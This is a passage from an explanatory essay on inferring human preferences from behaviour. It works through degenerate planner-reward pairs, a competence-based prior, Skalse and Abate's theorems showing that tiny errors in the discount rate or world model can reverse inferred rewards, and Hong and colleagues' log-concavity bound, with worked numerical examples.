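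The reply is less convincing when physicists ask what would have happened in circumstances that never arose, because a law that only lists actual events doesn't cover those circumstances. If simplicity is a good guide to laws in such cases, as many people believe, then the existence of short degenerate explanations does not show that simplicity must fail as a guide to preferences.

### Other measures of simplicity

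Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, and the greedy pair seems inefficient to run. To find the action with the highest reward, the greedy planner evaluates R_π for every available action, and each evaluation runs the whole policy again. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two complexity measures that include running time. Kt adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, and KT adds the running time itself.

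The indifferent planner with zero reward is unaffected, because it runs the policy once and never calls the reward function. For the greedy pair, the effect depends heavily on the measure. With 1,000 actions to compare, running the policy 1,000 times instead of once adds only about 10 to Kt, if the logarithm is to base 2, but adds 999 times the policy's running time to KT.

Armstrong and Mindermann avoid the extra running time by letting the planner read the reward function's source code instead of only querying it for values. If the code has the form "return 1 if the action is what π would do", the planner detects this, extracts π and runs it once. Otherwise it behaves as the ordinary greedy planner. The length and running time of the planner-reward pair are then only slightly greater than those of the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof, and for the greedy and anti-greedy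 pairs it depends on allowing planners to read source code, which the original definition did not.

Limiting the complexity of only the reward function or only the planner would not help either, because the zero reward is as simple as a reward function can be, and the greedy and anti-greedy planners are about as simple as planners can be. Some people have suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the reward should be comparably complex. This would exclude all three degenerate pairs, since each has nearly all its complexity in either the planner or the reward. But a simple rule can divide the states into two groups and use a different degenerate pair for each. For example, the woman might want nothing and act from habit on odd dates, and on even dates want to do exactly what she does. Both the planner and the reward are then complex. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason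 to think that a reasonable pair would be simpler than this one. They add that most such suggestions come from a wish to avoid the result, not from a principled account of why planners and rewards should be equally complex.

### Requiring competence

A different response is to require that people be good at getting what they supposedly want. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, agrees that one can give any policy a utility function that rewards following precisely that policy. (A utility function has the same role as a reward function.) She nevertheless argues against Armstrong and Mindermann that it is possible to assign utility functions on the basis of behaviour. One formula of hers makes the probability of a utility function U proportional to

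2^(−K(U)) / P(a randomly drawn policy does at least as well by U as the agent's own)

The numerator favours simple goals. The denominator favours goals at which the agent is unusually successful, since few random policies will match it.

Suppose the woman's policy has a complexity of 1,000 bits, her true utility function has a complexity of 300 bits, and random policies come from a simplicity prior. If a random policy does at least as well as hers by her true utility function with probability 2⁻⁸⁰⁰, that function scores 2⁻³⁰⁰ / 2⁻⁸⁰⁰ = 2⁵⁰⁰, far more than three alternatives. The zero function scores about 1, because it is very simple but every policy does equally well by it. The function that rewards her for doing exactly what she does also scores about 1, because it takes about 1,000 bits to describe and only her own policy does as well by it, which the prior draws with probability about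 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The negative of her true utility function scores about 2⁻³⁰⁰, because nearly every policy does better than hers by it.

The result depends on how the formula samples random policies and measures complexity. If random policies chose each action by chance, every further action would make the woman's exact behaviour harder to match, while the program describing that behaviour would stay the same length. The function that rewards her for doing exactly what she does would eventually get the highest score. The complexity measure also has to account for both program length and computation. If it counted only length, "do whatever is best by U" would describe an excellent policy and be hardly more complex than U, so policies at least as good as the woman's would never be rare enough to give any goal a high score.

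With those details in place, the formula avoids both the degenerate pairs and the negated pair by adding an assumption about the planner, that people achieve their own goals much better than a random policy would. If a smoker has wanted to quit for twenty years but buys a packet every morning, his behaviour serves the goal of smoking much better than the goal of quitting, so the formula favours the conclusion that he wants to smoke. It also favours the simpler of two goals that someone achieves equally well. If people's behaviour served human happiness and a certain chemical state of the brain about equally well, and the chemical state were easier to specify, the learner would conclude that they wanted the chemical state.

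*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) uses a related criterion. A decision is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming it optimises that function. The measure gives a score of zero to goals the agent cannot affect, which rules out the zero reward. But the woman's behaviour perfectly fits the goal of doing exactly what she does, so a learner that used the measure to choose among all possible goals would still need to restrict which goals it considers.

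Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that judging goal-directedness by predictive success also conflates having a goal with being able to reach it. They describe a mouse looking for cheese in a maze that contains none. No route is better than any other, so a mouse that is searching looks the same as one that is wandering. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective quantity and that measuring it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. The post *Goal-directedness* similarly objects that having a goal should be mostly independent of competence, but a goal predicts an agent's behaviour badly if the agent is bad at pursuing it.

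Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a method by Everitt and colleagues that tries to separate an agent's goals from its abilities. An experimenter first estimates what the agent can do in controlled tasks, then calculates the best behaviour possible with those abilities and compares it with what the agent does. This allows for an agent that wants something but isn't good at getting it. But the estimate of its abilities assumes that the agent was trying in the controlled tasks. If the woman fails to find the quickest route to work when an experimenter asks her to, she may be unable to or she may not want to.

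## A discount rate or world model that is slightly wrong

Practical methods for inferring rewards fix one model of the human in advance, usually optimal choice, Boltzmann-rational choice or maximal causal entropy. These models have parameters, such as the person's discount rate and the transition function she plans with, and nobody knows their correct values exactly. Published estimates of people's discount rates, for instance, cover a fairly wide range. Even a model with the right general form will therefore have some parameters slightly wrong.

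Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that if the discount rate or the transition function is wrong, no standard model guarantees that a learner will infer exactly the right optimal policies or exactly the right ranking of all policies. They still expected small errors to matter little, because the inferred ranking would "presumably" be similar to the true one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured how far apart the two rankings can be. They proved that an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate or the transition function is enough to make the inferred reward function badly wrong.

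### What robustness requires

As before, g is the person's actual planner, f is the learner's human model, and the learner settles on some reward function R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R\*). Several reward functions may satisfy this equation, and nothing in the data determines which one the learner picks. Skalse and Abate therefore require all of them to be close to the true one. They call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

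1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
3. f can produce every policy that g can produce.
4. f and g are not the same function.

The main condition, on f(R₁) = g(R₂), means that a learner who assumes f and observes someone who follows g will infer a reward within ε of the true one. The condition on f(R₁) = f(R₂) requires the same accuracy when the learner's model is correct. Without it, f could count as robust even if it gave the same behaviour for rewards more than ε apart, as long as g never produced that behaviour. The condition on what f can produce ensures that the learner never observes behaviour its model treats as impossible, which different algorithms would handle differently.

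### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

A reward function is a list of numbers, so the difference between two reward functions can be measured as the Euclidean distance between their lists. Hong and colleagues used this distance when they found conditions under which small model errors stay small. But tripling every reward moves a reward function a long way by this measure without changing how it ranks policies. A reward function that favours tea over coffee by 0.001 is also very close to one that favours coffee over tea by 0.001, although they rank the drinks in opposite orders.

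Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance instead, which depends only on how the reward functions rank policies. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take all the reward functions that differ from R only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution, and choose the one with the smallest length (the square root of the sum of its squared rewards). Call it c(R).
2. Divide c(R) by its length to get s(R), which has length 1. If c(R) is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
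3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the results for the two reward functions.

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

Choosing the smallest version removes changes that don't affect choices, and dividing by the length removes differences in scale. The distance is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and 1 exactly when they rank them in reverse.

Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between tea, coffee and water, with rewards of 3, 2 and 1. With only one state, potential shaping can only add the same constant to all three rewards, so the version with the smallest length is (1, 0, −1). Dividing by its length gives (1, 0, −1)/√2. If a learner swaps the rewards for tea and coffee and infers 2, 3 and 1, the same steps give (0, 1, −1)/√2. The difference between these two lists has length 1, and the distance is half of that, 0.5. A machine that used the inferred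 rewards would serve coffee, so the person would lose 1 unit of reward, half the difference between the best drink and the worst. Rewards of 30, 20 and 10 would be at distance 0 from the true ones, and rewards of 1, 2 and 3 would be at distance 1.

A distance of 0.5 is important in the theorems below. Skalse and Abate describe reward functions this far apart as nearly orthogonal, but by their formula 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal reward functions are about 0.71 apart. Any reward function that ranks some policies above others is also 0.5 from one that ranks all policies equally. A learner could therefore ignore the data, always report that the person is indifferent between all policies, and never be more than 0.5 from the truth.

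The distance also limits how much harm an inferred reward function can do. Write J₁(π) for the value of a policy π under the true reward function R₁. If the inferred reward function R₂ ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

where U is a constant, and the maximum and minimum are over all policies. A switch from π₁ to π₂ on the advice of R₂ can thus lose only a limited share of the range between the best and worst policies. A similar bound holds in the other direction, so a large distance means that a switch of this kind can be costly. Any other measure with both properties agrees with the STARC distance up to constant factors, which is why Skalse and Abate consider it the right one.

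### Errors that do no harm

Some errors in the human model don't affect the ranking. For example, a learner that assumes β = 2 when the true value is 1 halves every difference in value, so the ranking stays the same. Skalse and Abate proved that β is the only thing a learner with the Boltzmann-rational model can get wrong and still be sure of the right ranking. A wrong weight on unpredictability in the maximal causal entropy model also leaves the ranking unchanged.

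A learner that needs only the optimal policies can tolerate much more error. Suppose the person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water chooses tea 40% of the time, water 35% and coffee 25%, perhaps because the water is closest. A learner with the Boltzmann-rational model wrongly infers that she prefers water to coffee, but it still identifies tea as her favourite. In any environment, this learner is guaranteed to infer the right optimal policies if, and only if, the person takes every action at least sometimes and takes the best action most often.

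Random slips and noise that varies with the time of day both satisfy this requirement, but systematic mistakes may not. The woman who forgets that the bakery is shut on Mondays is more likely to take the worse route than the better one that day, so the learner wrongly infers that she likes walking to a closed bakery.

The model of optimal choice is not robust to any misspecification. A learner that uses it treats every observed action as one of the best available, so it gets the set of best actions wrong as soon as the person takes a worse one. The learner's ranking of policies is unreliable even if the person is optimal, because reward functions that rank policies differently can lead to the same optimal behaviour.

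For the Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models, Skalse and Abate also describe every error that keeps the inferred reward within ε of the truth. The person must behave exactly as the learner's model would predict for someone with slightly different wants. In symbols, g(R) = f(t(R)), where t moves no reward function by more than ε. This condition allows a bias that makes the woman act as if she were a little fonder of croissants. It's hard to tell from the condition alone whether a realistic error meets it, so they examine errors in the discount rate and the transition function separately.

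### An error of 0.01 in the discount rate

The theorem on discount rates covers any human model in which potential shaping, at the model's own discount rate, leaves behaviour unchanged, as it does in all three standard models. The only other requirement is that the person's actions affect what happens next. If the learner then assumes one discount rate and the person has another, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, however close the rates are.

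An example for the walk to work shows why. Suppose the first leg through the park has a reward of 1 and every other leg has 0, so the woman prefers the park by 1 at any discount rate. Her actual rate is 0.98, but the learner assumes 0.99. Now give the bakery a potential of 1 and scale it up by 1,000. Potential shaping at the learner's rate adds 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 to the leg into the bakery and subtracts 1,000 from the leg out of it. The value of the bakery route changes by

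990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0 at a discount rate of 0.99

990 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 10 at a discount rate of 0.98

The learner assumes that her discount rate is 0.99. At that rate, both reward functions predict the same behaviour, so the learner can't tell them apart. But at her actual rate, the original reward function favours the park by 1 and the shaped one favours the bakery by 9. If the learner settles on the shaped one, it infers the opposite of her preference.

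The example is a numerical version of one in an appendix by Skalse and Abate, where an agent can go straight to its destination or stop at another state on the way. They show that shaping with a potential of size x leaves a residue of (γ₁ − γ₂)x when the discount rates γ₁ and γ₂ differ. A smaller mismatch leaves the same residue if x is proportionally larger. If the rates differed by 0.0001, a potential of 100,000 would again leave a residue of 10.

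The theorem's figure of 0.5 comes from considering the shaping term by itself. Let R† be the reward function that gives 990 for entering the bakery, −1,000 for leaving it, and 0 for everything else. At a discount rate of 0.99, someone with this reward function is indifferent between the routes, and so is someone with its negative, −R†. At 0.98, R† favours the bakery by 10 and −R† favours the park by 10, so the distance between them is 1. A learner that assumes 0.99 therefore can't distinguish two reward functions that are exact opposites when compared at 0.98.

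The inferred reward function can also be far from the true one when the two are compared at the learner's rate of 0.99. The same construction with 980 in place of 990 gives two people with a rate of 0.98 who behave identically but whose reward functions are opposites at 0.99. The learner therefore infers the same reward function for both. The true reward functions are 1 apart, so the inferred one must be at least 0.5 away from one of them. Any rate used for the comparison differs from the learner's rate or the person's, so at least one of these arguments always applies.

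If a choice has lasting consequences, the rewards can be much smaller than the absurd-sounding 990 and −1,000 for parts of a walk to work. Suppose moving into a flat has a reward of 0.99, and the noise there costs 0.01 in every month afterwards. At a monthly discount rate of 0.99, the noise exactly cancels the initial reward, so the move is worth 0. At 0.98, later months count for less and the move is worth 0.5. The change in rate has only a small effect on the discounted cost of each month's noise, but these effects add up to 0.5. Staying put for a single reward of 0.3 is therefore better than moving at a rate of 0.99 and worse at 0.98.

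Large rewards that nearly cancel are not unusual either. Someone who dreads an operation but expects to be healthier after it faces a large negative reward now and a large positive one later. If the rewards are -980 now and 1,000 one period later, the operation has a net value of 0 at a discount factor of 0.98 and 10 at 0.99.

Skalse and Abate found the result surprising because reinforcement learning researchers often choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to work out afterwards which rate an agent used. With people, the learner may also be wrong about the form of discounting. All three standard models multiply a reward's value by the same factor for every step of delay. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research in which hyperbolic discounting, where value falls steeply at first and then more slowly, describes people better. They leave open whether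 a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic models.

### A wrong model of the world

A very similar theorem holds for transition functions. It covers any human model in which S'-redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged, including all three standard models. If the learner's transition function differs from the one the person plans with, even for a single action in a single state, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5.

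Suppose the learner assumes that the bakery is open on 90% of mornings, while the woman plans using 89%. Suppose also that the reward for finding it open rises by 100 and the reward for finding it shut falls by 900. The learner calculates an average change in reward of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0, so it expects her to behave as before, but by her figure the average change is 0.89 × 100 − 0.11 × 900 = −10. An error of one percentage point in the probability that the bakery is open has the same effect as an error of 0.01 in the discount rate.

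Skalse and Abate give an example with a larger error, in which an agent moves around a grid whose edges wrap round. On slippery ground, an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for any move to the right, including diagonals, and −1 for any move to the left. A second gives −1 for a straight move right and 2 for a diagonal one, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On slippery ground, both give an average of 1 for trying to go right, −1 for trying to go left and 0 for trying to go up or down. On firm ground, where the agent always goes straight, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left. A learner that watches the agent only on slippery ground can't tell which reward function the agent has.

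This theorem surprised Skalse and Abate less than the one on discount rates. It is fairly obvious that an observer who misjudges what someone expects to happen may also misjudge what she wants, but less obvious that the second error has no useful upper limit even when the first is tiny.

### Nearly identical policies

Instead of varying a particular parameter, one could require that f and g always lead to similar behaviour. This would cover any bias that changes a person's choices only slightly, as well as sampling error, since in practice a learner estimates the person's policy from a limited number of choices.

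Skalse and Abate call g a δ-perturbation of f if the policies f(R) and g(R) are at most δ apart for every reward function R. They prove that f is ε-robust to all δ-perturbations whose policies f can also produce if and only if f maps any two reward functions more than ε apart to policies more than δ apart.

To prove this, first suppose f separates reward functions well, and the learner infers R₁ when the truth is R₂, so that f(R₁) = g(R₂). Since g is a δ-perturbation of f, g(R₂) is within δ of f(R₂), and therefore so is f(R₁). Because f separates reward functions well, R₁ and R₂ must be within ε of each other. If f does not separate reward functions well, there are two distant reward functions with similar policies. Let g swap these two policies and otherwise match f. Then g is a small perturbation of f, but the learner mistakes each reward function for the other.

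No continuous human model separates reward functions well enough, for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. A model is continuous if small changes in the rewards cause only small changes in the policy. The Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models are both continuous.

The reason is easiest to see when a person is nearly indifferent. Suppose tea is worth 0.001 more to her than coffee. With β = 1, she chooses tea with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.001)), or 50.025% of the time. If coffee were worth 0.001 more, she would choose tea 49.975% of the time. The two reward functions are at the maximum distance of 1, but the policies differ by only 0.05 percentage points. A slight tendency to take whichever drink is on the left could reverse the inferred ranking. Even without any bias, a learner would need about 16 million observed choices to reduce the margin of sampling error (two standard errors)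 to 0.025 percentage points.

Skalse and Abate proved that the problem remains even if we exclude reward functions that are very close to zero, for instance by requiring all of them to have the same length. Rewards of 5.0005 for tea and 4.9995 for coffee have exactly the same length as rewards of 4.9995 and 5.0005, and neither pair is close to zero. Nearly all of the length comes from the reward that both drinks share, which doesn't affect the choice. In larger environments, potential shaping can add length in the same way.

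Requiring a minimum length for c(R), the reward after the STARC calculation removes its irrelevant part, would exclude the example. But this amounts to assuming that the person is never close to indifferent between all her options.

### Whether near-indifference matters

If tea is worth only 0.001 more than coffee, a person served the wrong drink loses only 0.001 in reward. The STARC distance doesn't show how small this loss is, because it divides every reward function by its length. The bound on harm doesn't show it either, because it gives the loss as a share of the range between the best and worst policies. Skalse and Abate write that the example of near-zero rewards is "not too concerning by itself", since people are unlikely to have such rewards and a learner is unlikely to infer them.

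However, the choice rate can be close to 50% even when much is at stake. If tea is worth 1 more than coffee and β is 0.001, the person also chooses tea 50.025% of the time. Someone who decides almost at random about something important looks just like someone who barely cares, so a learner that is wrong about β can badly misjudge the stakes.

The objection is also weaker against the theorems on discount rates and transition functions. In the walk-to-work example, the learner that settles on the shaped reward function chooses the bakery for a woman who prefers the park by 1, which is the entire difference between her two options.

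### Learning and planning with the same mistake

The theorems on discount rates and transition functions depend on ordinary reward ambiguity. In the walk, this ambiguity is harmless when only one discount rate is involved but harmful when two different rates are used. Skalse and Abate first prove that the standard models leave too much ambiguity for a learned reward function to transfer safely to a new discount rate or transition function, then derive the misspecification results from this.

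So some learners can be wrong about the discount rate and still choose well. Suppose a machine uses the Boltzmann-rational model to infer the woman's reward function at a discount rate of 0.99, then plans for her at the same rate in the same environment. Any reward function it infers reproduces her choice frequencies, so in each state the machine picks the action she takes most often. If she really is Boltzmann-rational with a rate of 0.98, that action is also the best one by her own reward function at her own rate. With the shaped reward function, the machine sends her to the bakery only if it plans at 0.98. An engineer who measured her discount rate correctly and updated the planner without inferring the rewards again would make the machine's choices worse.

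This is only partly reassuring for value learning. A machine that learns and plans in one environment could have copied the woman's most frequent action in each state without inferring any rewards. In new environments, where a reward function would be more useful than copying her actions, the two mistakes may not cancel.

### Restricting the possible rewards

The counterexamples rely on pairs of reward functions that the learner cannot tell apart but that differ at another discount rate or under another transition function. If the learner could rule out one member of each pair in advance, the theorems would no longer apply. Skalse and Abate consider two restrictions of this kind.

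One way to avoid the theorem on discount rates is to allow rewards for only a single transition. The theorem then no longer applies, because no two such reward functions differ by potential shaping. But Skalse and Abate point out that this works only because the discount rate then has no effect on which policies are optimal. This restriction also rules out most of what people want, such as both avoiding queues and getting croissants.

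The other restriction lets the reward depend on the state and the action but not on the outcome. This excludes the example in which the woman gains 100 from finding the bakery open and loses 900 from finding it shut. But the same effect can return if "at the open bakery" and "at the shut bakery" are separate states. For example, the reward for walking on could be made 100 lower at the open bakery and 900 higher at the shut one. These changes depend only on the state and the action. They average zero if the bakery is open on 90% of mornings, and 10, before discounting, if it is open on 89%. Skalse and Abate noted in 2023 that S'-redistribution alone can't produce new reward functions within this restricted set, but that combining it with potential shaping can.

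Any restricted set must also include the person's true reward function, which the learner doesn't know. Removing these counterexamples also does not make a model robust. A Boltzmann-rational learner is guaranteed to get the right ranking within the restricted set only if the error in the transition function affects behaviour the way a change of temperature would. Skalse and Abate conclude that the overall picture is mostly unchanged.

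A softer approach treats some reward functions as unlikely instead of impossible. A learner that assigned higher probability to reward functions with small values would correctly choose the plain reward function for the walk over the one with 990 and −1,000. It would be less reliable at inferring the rewards of someone facing an operation, because that person's true rewards are large and nearly cancel.

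### How likely the worst case is

All these theorems concern the worst case. One pair of reward functions that the learner confuses is enough to show that a model is not robust, even if the learner would do well for almost everyone. Skalse and Abate accept this and describe how to make the analysis more probabilistic. Suppose the true reward function belongs to some set of plausible ones with 95% probability, and the learner always picks a reward function from that set when one fits. If the human model is ε-robust within the set, then the learner is within ε of the truth with at least 95% probability. This argument requires describing the set of plausible human rewards and proving robustness within it, which they leave to future work.

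They advise caution when using IRL to find out what people want. They recommend inspecting the inferred reward functions, combining behaviour with other sources of data, and using planning methods that allow for errors in the reward. They also call for algorithms that withstand misspecification, and cite one by Viano and colleagues (2021) for learners whose transition function is wrong. Since their analysis is purely theoretical and assumes unlimited data, they suggest experiments on how much misspecification affects the inferred rewards in practice.

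## Small biases in demonstrators: the worst case and the usual case

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (ICLR 2023) had already run experiments on misspecification before Skalse and Abate called for them. They wanted to know whether more accurate human models lead to more accurate inferred reward functions. They proved that this is not always so, because an adversary could find tiny biases that make the inferred reward badly wrong. They also proved that the inferred reward does become more accurate under a certain condition on the human model, and it did so in their experiments with more ordinary biases.

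In Hong and colleagues' setup, a list of numbers θ specifies the reward function. It might contain the reward for reaching a goal and the penalty for stepping on a hazard. The learner chooses the θ for which its human model gives the observed actions the highest probability. The error is the squared Euclidean distance between the inferred θ and the true one.

### Measuring the error in a human model

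They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts another. If p(a) is the probability that a person takes action a, and q(a) is the probability that the model gives it, the divergence is

D(p, q) = sum over actions a of p(a) × log(p(a) / q(a))

Suppose the woman who walks to work takes the bakery route 73% of the time and the model predicts 80%. The divergence is 0.73 × log(0.73/0.80) + 0.27 × log(0.27/0.20), or about 0.014. If the model predicts 99%, the divergence is about 0.67. It is zero only when the prediction is exactly right, and infinite if the model assigns zero probability to something she sometimes does. For small errors, doubling the gap between the two percentages roughly quadruples the divergence.

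Hong and colleagues combine the divergences across states in two ways. One measure takes the largest divergence in any state. The other takes the average, weighted by how often the person is in each state. If the model is wrong about what the woman would do in a fire, and she never encounters one, the worst-case measure includes that error but the weighted average gives it no weight.

### How a tiny bias can reverse the inference

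The negative theorem is that, when actions are continuous, a human model can be arbitrarily close to the person's actual planner and still lead to an enormous error in θ. Hong and colleagues show this with a bandit, an environment with a single state, in which the learner observes one action and the bias affects only a narrow range of actions around it.

A heating dial that runs from 0 (cold) to 1 (warm) can illustrate the mechanism. How much a person likes warmth is represented by θ, also between 0 and 1. The learner models someone with θ = 1 as choosing setting a with probability density 2a, and someone with θ = 0 as choosing it with density 2(1 − a). For values in between, the model averages the two densities, with weight θ on the first. The learner sees the person choose a single setting, 0.9. Under its model, the density of that choice rises linearly from 0.2 at θ = 0 to 1.8 at θ = 1,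 so the learner infers that the person loves warmth.

Now suppose that the dial has a scratch at 0.9, and the pointer tends to catch in it when people who like the cold turn the dial. The model leaves this out. For someone with θ = 0, the scratch raises the density from 0.2 to 10 in an interval 0.0001 wide. The effect weakens steadily as θ rises and disappears at θ = 1, where the density is still 1.8. A learner whose model included the scratch would therefore infer θ = 0 from the same observation instead of θ = 1, the opposite end of the range.

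The habit hardly changes anyone's behaviour. Someone with θ = 0 sets the dial within the sliver about once in 1,000 instead of once in 50,000 attempts, and the divergence is only about 0.003. If the sliver were ten times narrower, the divergence would be about 0.0003 and the inference would be just as wrong. This is possible because the inference depends on the density at exactly 0.9, while the divergence depends on probabilities over the whole dial.

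In this example the parameter moves as far as it can. More generally, a bias can move the estimate to whichever end of the range is farther away, which is always at least half the range. (Hong and colleagues state that the squared error can be at least half of the squared range. For an estimate in the middle, the correct figure is a quarter.)

The scratch has to be exactly at the observed setting, so whoever designs the bias needs to see the data first. If the learner watched someone with θ = 0 set the dial a thousand times, about one setting would fall in the sliver, and the rest would show that the person likes the cold. The construction also requires a continuum of actions. If there are only two routes to work and the model gives each a reasonable probability, no bias can make one fifty times more likely than the model predicts.

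Hong and colleagues call such biases adversarial and say their positive theorem is arguably more important. Later papers sometimes leave this out. *Supervised Reward Inference*, for instance, cites them only for the finding that arbitrarily small errors in a human model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the reward when actions are continuous.

### When the error stays in proportion

The positive theorem requires the human model to be strongly log-concave. Imagine plotting the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed behaviour against θ. The model is strongly log-concave if this curve bends downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least some positive number c. The curve then has a single peak, and falls away from it at least as fast as a parabola of curvature c. Under this condition,

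(distance between inferred θ and true θ)² ≤ (2/c) × (weighted divergence)

The proof is short if the learner has unlimited data. Its expected loss L(θ) is the average, over the person's actual actions, of minus the log-probability that the model gives them. It can be split into two parts:

L(θ) = H + D(θ)

H measures how inherently unpredictable the person's behaviour is, and does not depend on θ. D(θ) is the weighted divergence between the person's actual behaviour and what the model predicts for someone with parameter θ. The true parameter is θ\*, and the learner infers θ', which minimises L.

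1. A divergence is never negative, so L(θ') is at least H.
2. At the true parameter, L(θ\*) = H + D(θ\*). Here D(θ\*) is simply the error in the human model.
3. L(θ\*) is therefore above the minimum by at most D(θ\*).
4. Strong log-concavity of the model makes L strongly convex, so L rises by at least (c/2) × (distance)² as one moves away from its minimum. This gives (c/2) × (distance between θ' and θ\*)² ≤ D(θ\*), which is the theorem.

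The learner's model must be log-concave for the argument to work, but the person's real planner need not be. Her biases can take any form, as long as the model's predictions are close to her behaviour in the states she visits.

In the walk to work, let θ be how much the woman prefers the bakery route, with a true value of 1. The Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 predicts that she takes this route 73.1% of the time. Because of some small habit, she takes it 75% of the time. The divergence is about 0.0009. The learner infers that θ is log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10, so its error is 0.10. If the learner considers only values of θ between −2 and 2, then c is 0.105, and the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.13.

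If the learner considers values of θ between −10 and 10, however, c falls to 0.000045, so the same small divergence is compatible with an error of more than 6. People with strong preferences almost always make the same choice, which reveals little about how strong those preferences are, so the curve is nearly flat for large values of θ.

### Where the condition fails

In a single choice between options, the Boltzmann-rational model is log-concave if the rewards are linear in θ. With several steps it may not be, because the value of an action then depends on the best plan available afterwards, and taking the best of several plans can make the log-likelihood bend upwards. Hong and colleagues give a 3-by-3 grid in which log-concavity fails.

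A smaller case shows how this can happen. On Sundays the woman either stays at home, which is worth 0 to her, or goes out and then chooses between a café, worth θ, and a library, worth −θ. She would pick the better of the two, so going out is worth |θ|. The learner sees how often she leaves the house but not where she goes. If she leaves 88% of the time, a Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 implies that going out is worth 2. Both θ = 2 and θ = −2 fit perfectly, and everything between them fits worse, so the curve has two peaks. The learner may therefore infer the opposite of what she wants even though its model is exactly right.

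Following her to the café would settle it. In a bigger environment, however, it is hard to tell by inspection whether the observed choices remove every false peak. The maximal causal entropy model does better than some others because it is log-concave in a deterministic environment if the rewards are linear in θ, although the curvature may still be zero in some directions.

### What happens with ordinary biases

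Using the theorem also requires knowing how much divergence a given bias causes. Hong and colleagues prove a bound for myopia, where the person discounts the future more steeply than the learner assumes, but it is far too loose to be useful. With 5 actions, a maximum reward of 3, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound on the divergence is 500, which is more than is possible for any two policies in this setting. At a discount rate of 0.98, rewards between −3 and 3 add up to at most 150 in either direction, so the values of two actions differ by at most 300. With β = 1, the Boltzmann-rational model therefore never gives an action a log-probability much below −300, and no divergence can be much above 300.

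The claim that ordinary biases do limited damage therefore rests on experiments. Hong and colleagues used three gridworlds of 8 by 4 squares, in which a simulated agent tried to reach a goal worth 3. Its moves slipped 30% of the time, and the discount rate was 0.98. They gave the agent biases of varying strength, such as myopia or false beliefs about the effects of its actions. They then inferred rewards with a model that did not match the agent's behaviour, and compared the error in the model with the error in the inferred reward.

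They did the same with simulated pilots in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a spacecraft's engines to land it gently. The game is a harder test than a grid because position and speed vary continuously. They also trained a policy to imitate 10 human players and used it in place of the simulated pilots, to get evidence closer to real behaviour. In all of these settings, smaller errors in the human model were associated with smaller errors in the inferred reward, which is consistent with the positive theorem.

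Skalse and Abate proved that an error of 0.01 in the discount rate can lead a learner to infer the reverse of a preference. A simple calculation helps explain this much milder result. Suppose the only unknown is the reward for the goal, which is actually 3, the goal is 10 moves away, and moves never slip. (In an 8-by-4 grid without obstacles, no two squares are farther apart than this.) A person with a discount rate of 0.97 acts as if the goal were worth 3 × 0.97¹⁰ = 2.21 at the start. A learner that assumes 0.98 divides this by 0.98¹⁰ and infers a reward of 2.71, which is about 10% too low but still makes the goal clearly good. The learner cannot attribute the behaviour to a large reward for entering some square and a large penalty for leaving it, because its parameters don't include those rewards.

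The error grows with the delay. If the goal were 100 moves away, the same learner would infer a reward of 1.08. Small grids with few unknown rewards are therefore a favourable setting, but many consequences in people's lives arrive after far more than ten steps.

Other researchers have found a similar pattern. Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues (2021) simulated many biases from behavioural psychology and found large errors in the inferred reward when the human model was wrong, and smaller errors when it was less wrong. But these results, like those of Hong and colleagues, depend on which biases the experimenters chose.

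Adjusting the usual parameters may also fail to capture a bias. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes simulated drivers with limited attention, who plan with an incomplete picture of the ice, traffic cones and parked cars around them. The researchers generated 100 drives and looked for the combination of rewards, noise level, rate of random choices and discount rate that fitted them best. In one simple scenario, no combination reproduced the behaviour adequately. They picked the scenario to show that this can happen, and did not claim that the original model was nearly right. The theorem is not useful in such a case, because the divergence may be large whatever rewards the learner infers. The example does suggest that "small" is a strong assumption about human biases.

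The experiment with human players has its own limitation. The game makes a player's goal fairly clear, so researchers can check the inferred reward against it. They have no known goal to check against when they are trying to find out what someone wants from life.

### The dispute over distance

Skalse and Abate measure errors in the reward with the STARC distance rather than the Euclidean distance, because the STARC distance depends only on how reward functions rank policies. The following table compares the two measures for someone choosing between tea, coffee and, in the first two rows, water. The last column shows how much true reward the person loses if a machine serves the drink with the highest inferred reward.

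| True rewards | Inferred rewards | Euclidean distance | STARC distance | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 30, 20, 10 | 33.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.0005, −0.0005 | −0.0005, 0.0005 | 0.0014 | 1 | 0.001 |

Neither measure ranks the three errors by how much reward each one loses. The Euclidean distance is largest for the error that loses no reward, and the STARC distance is largest when the person barely cares which drink she gets.

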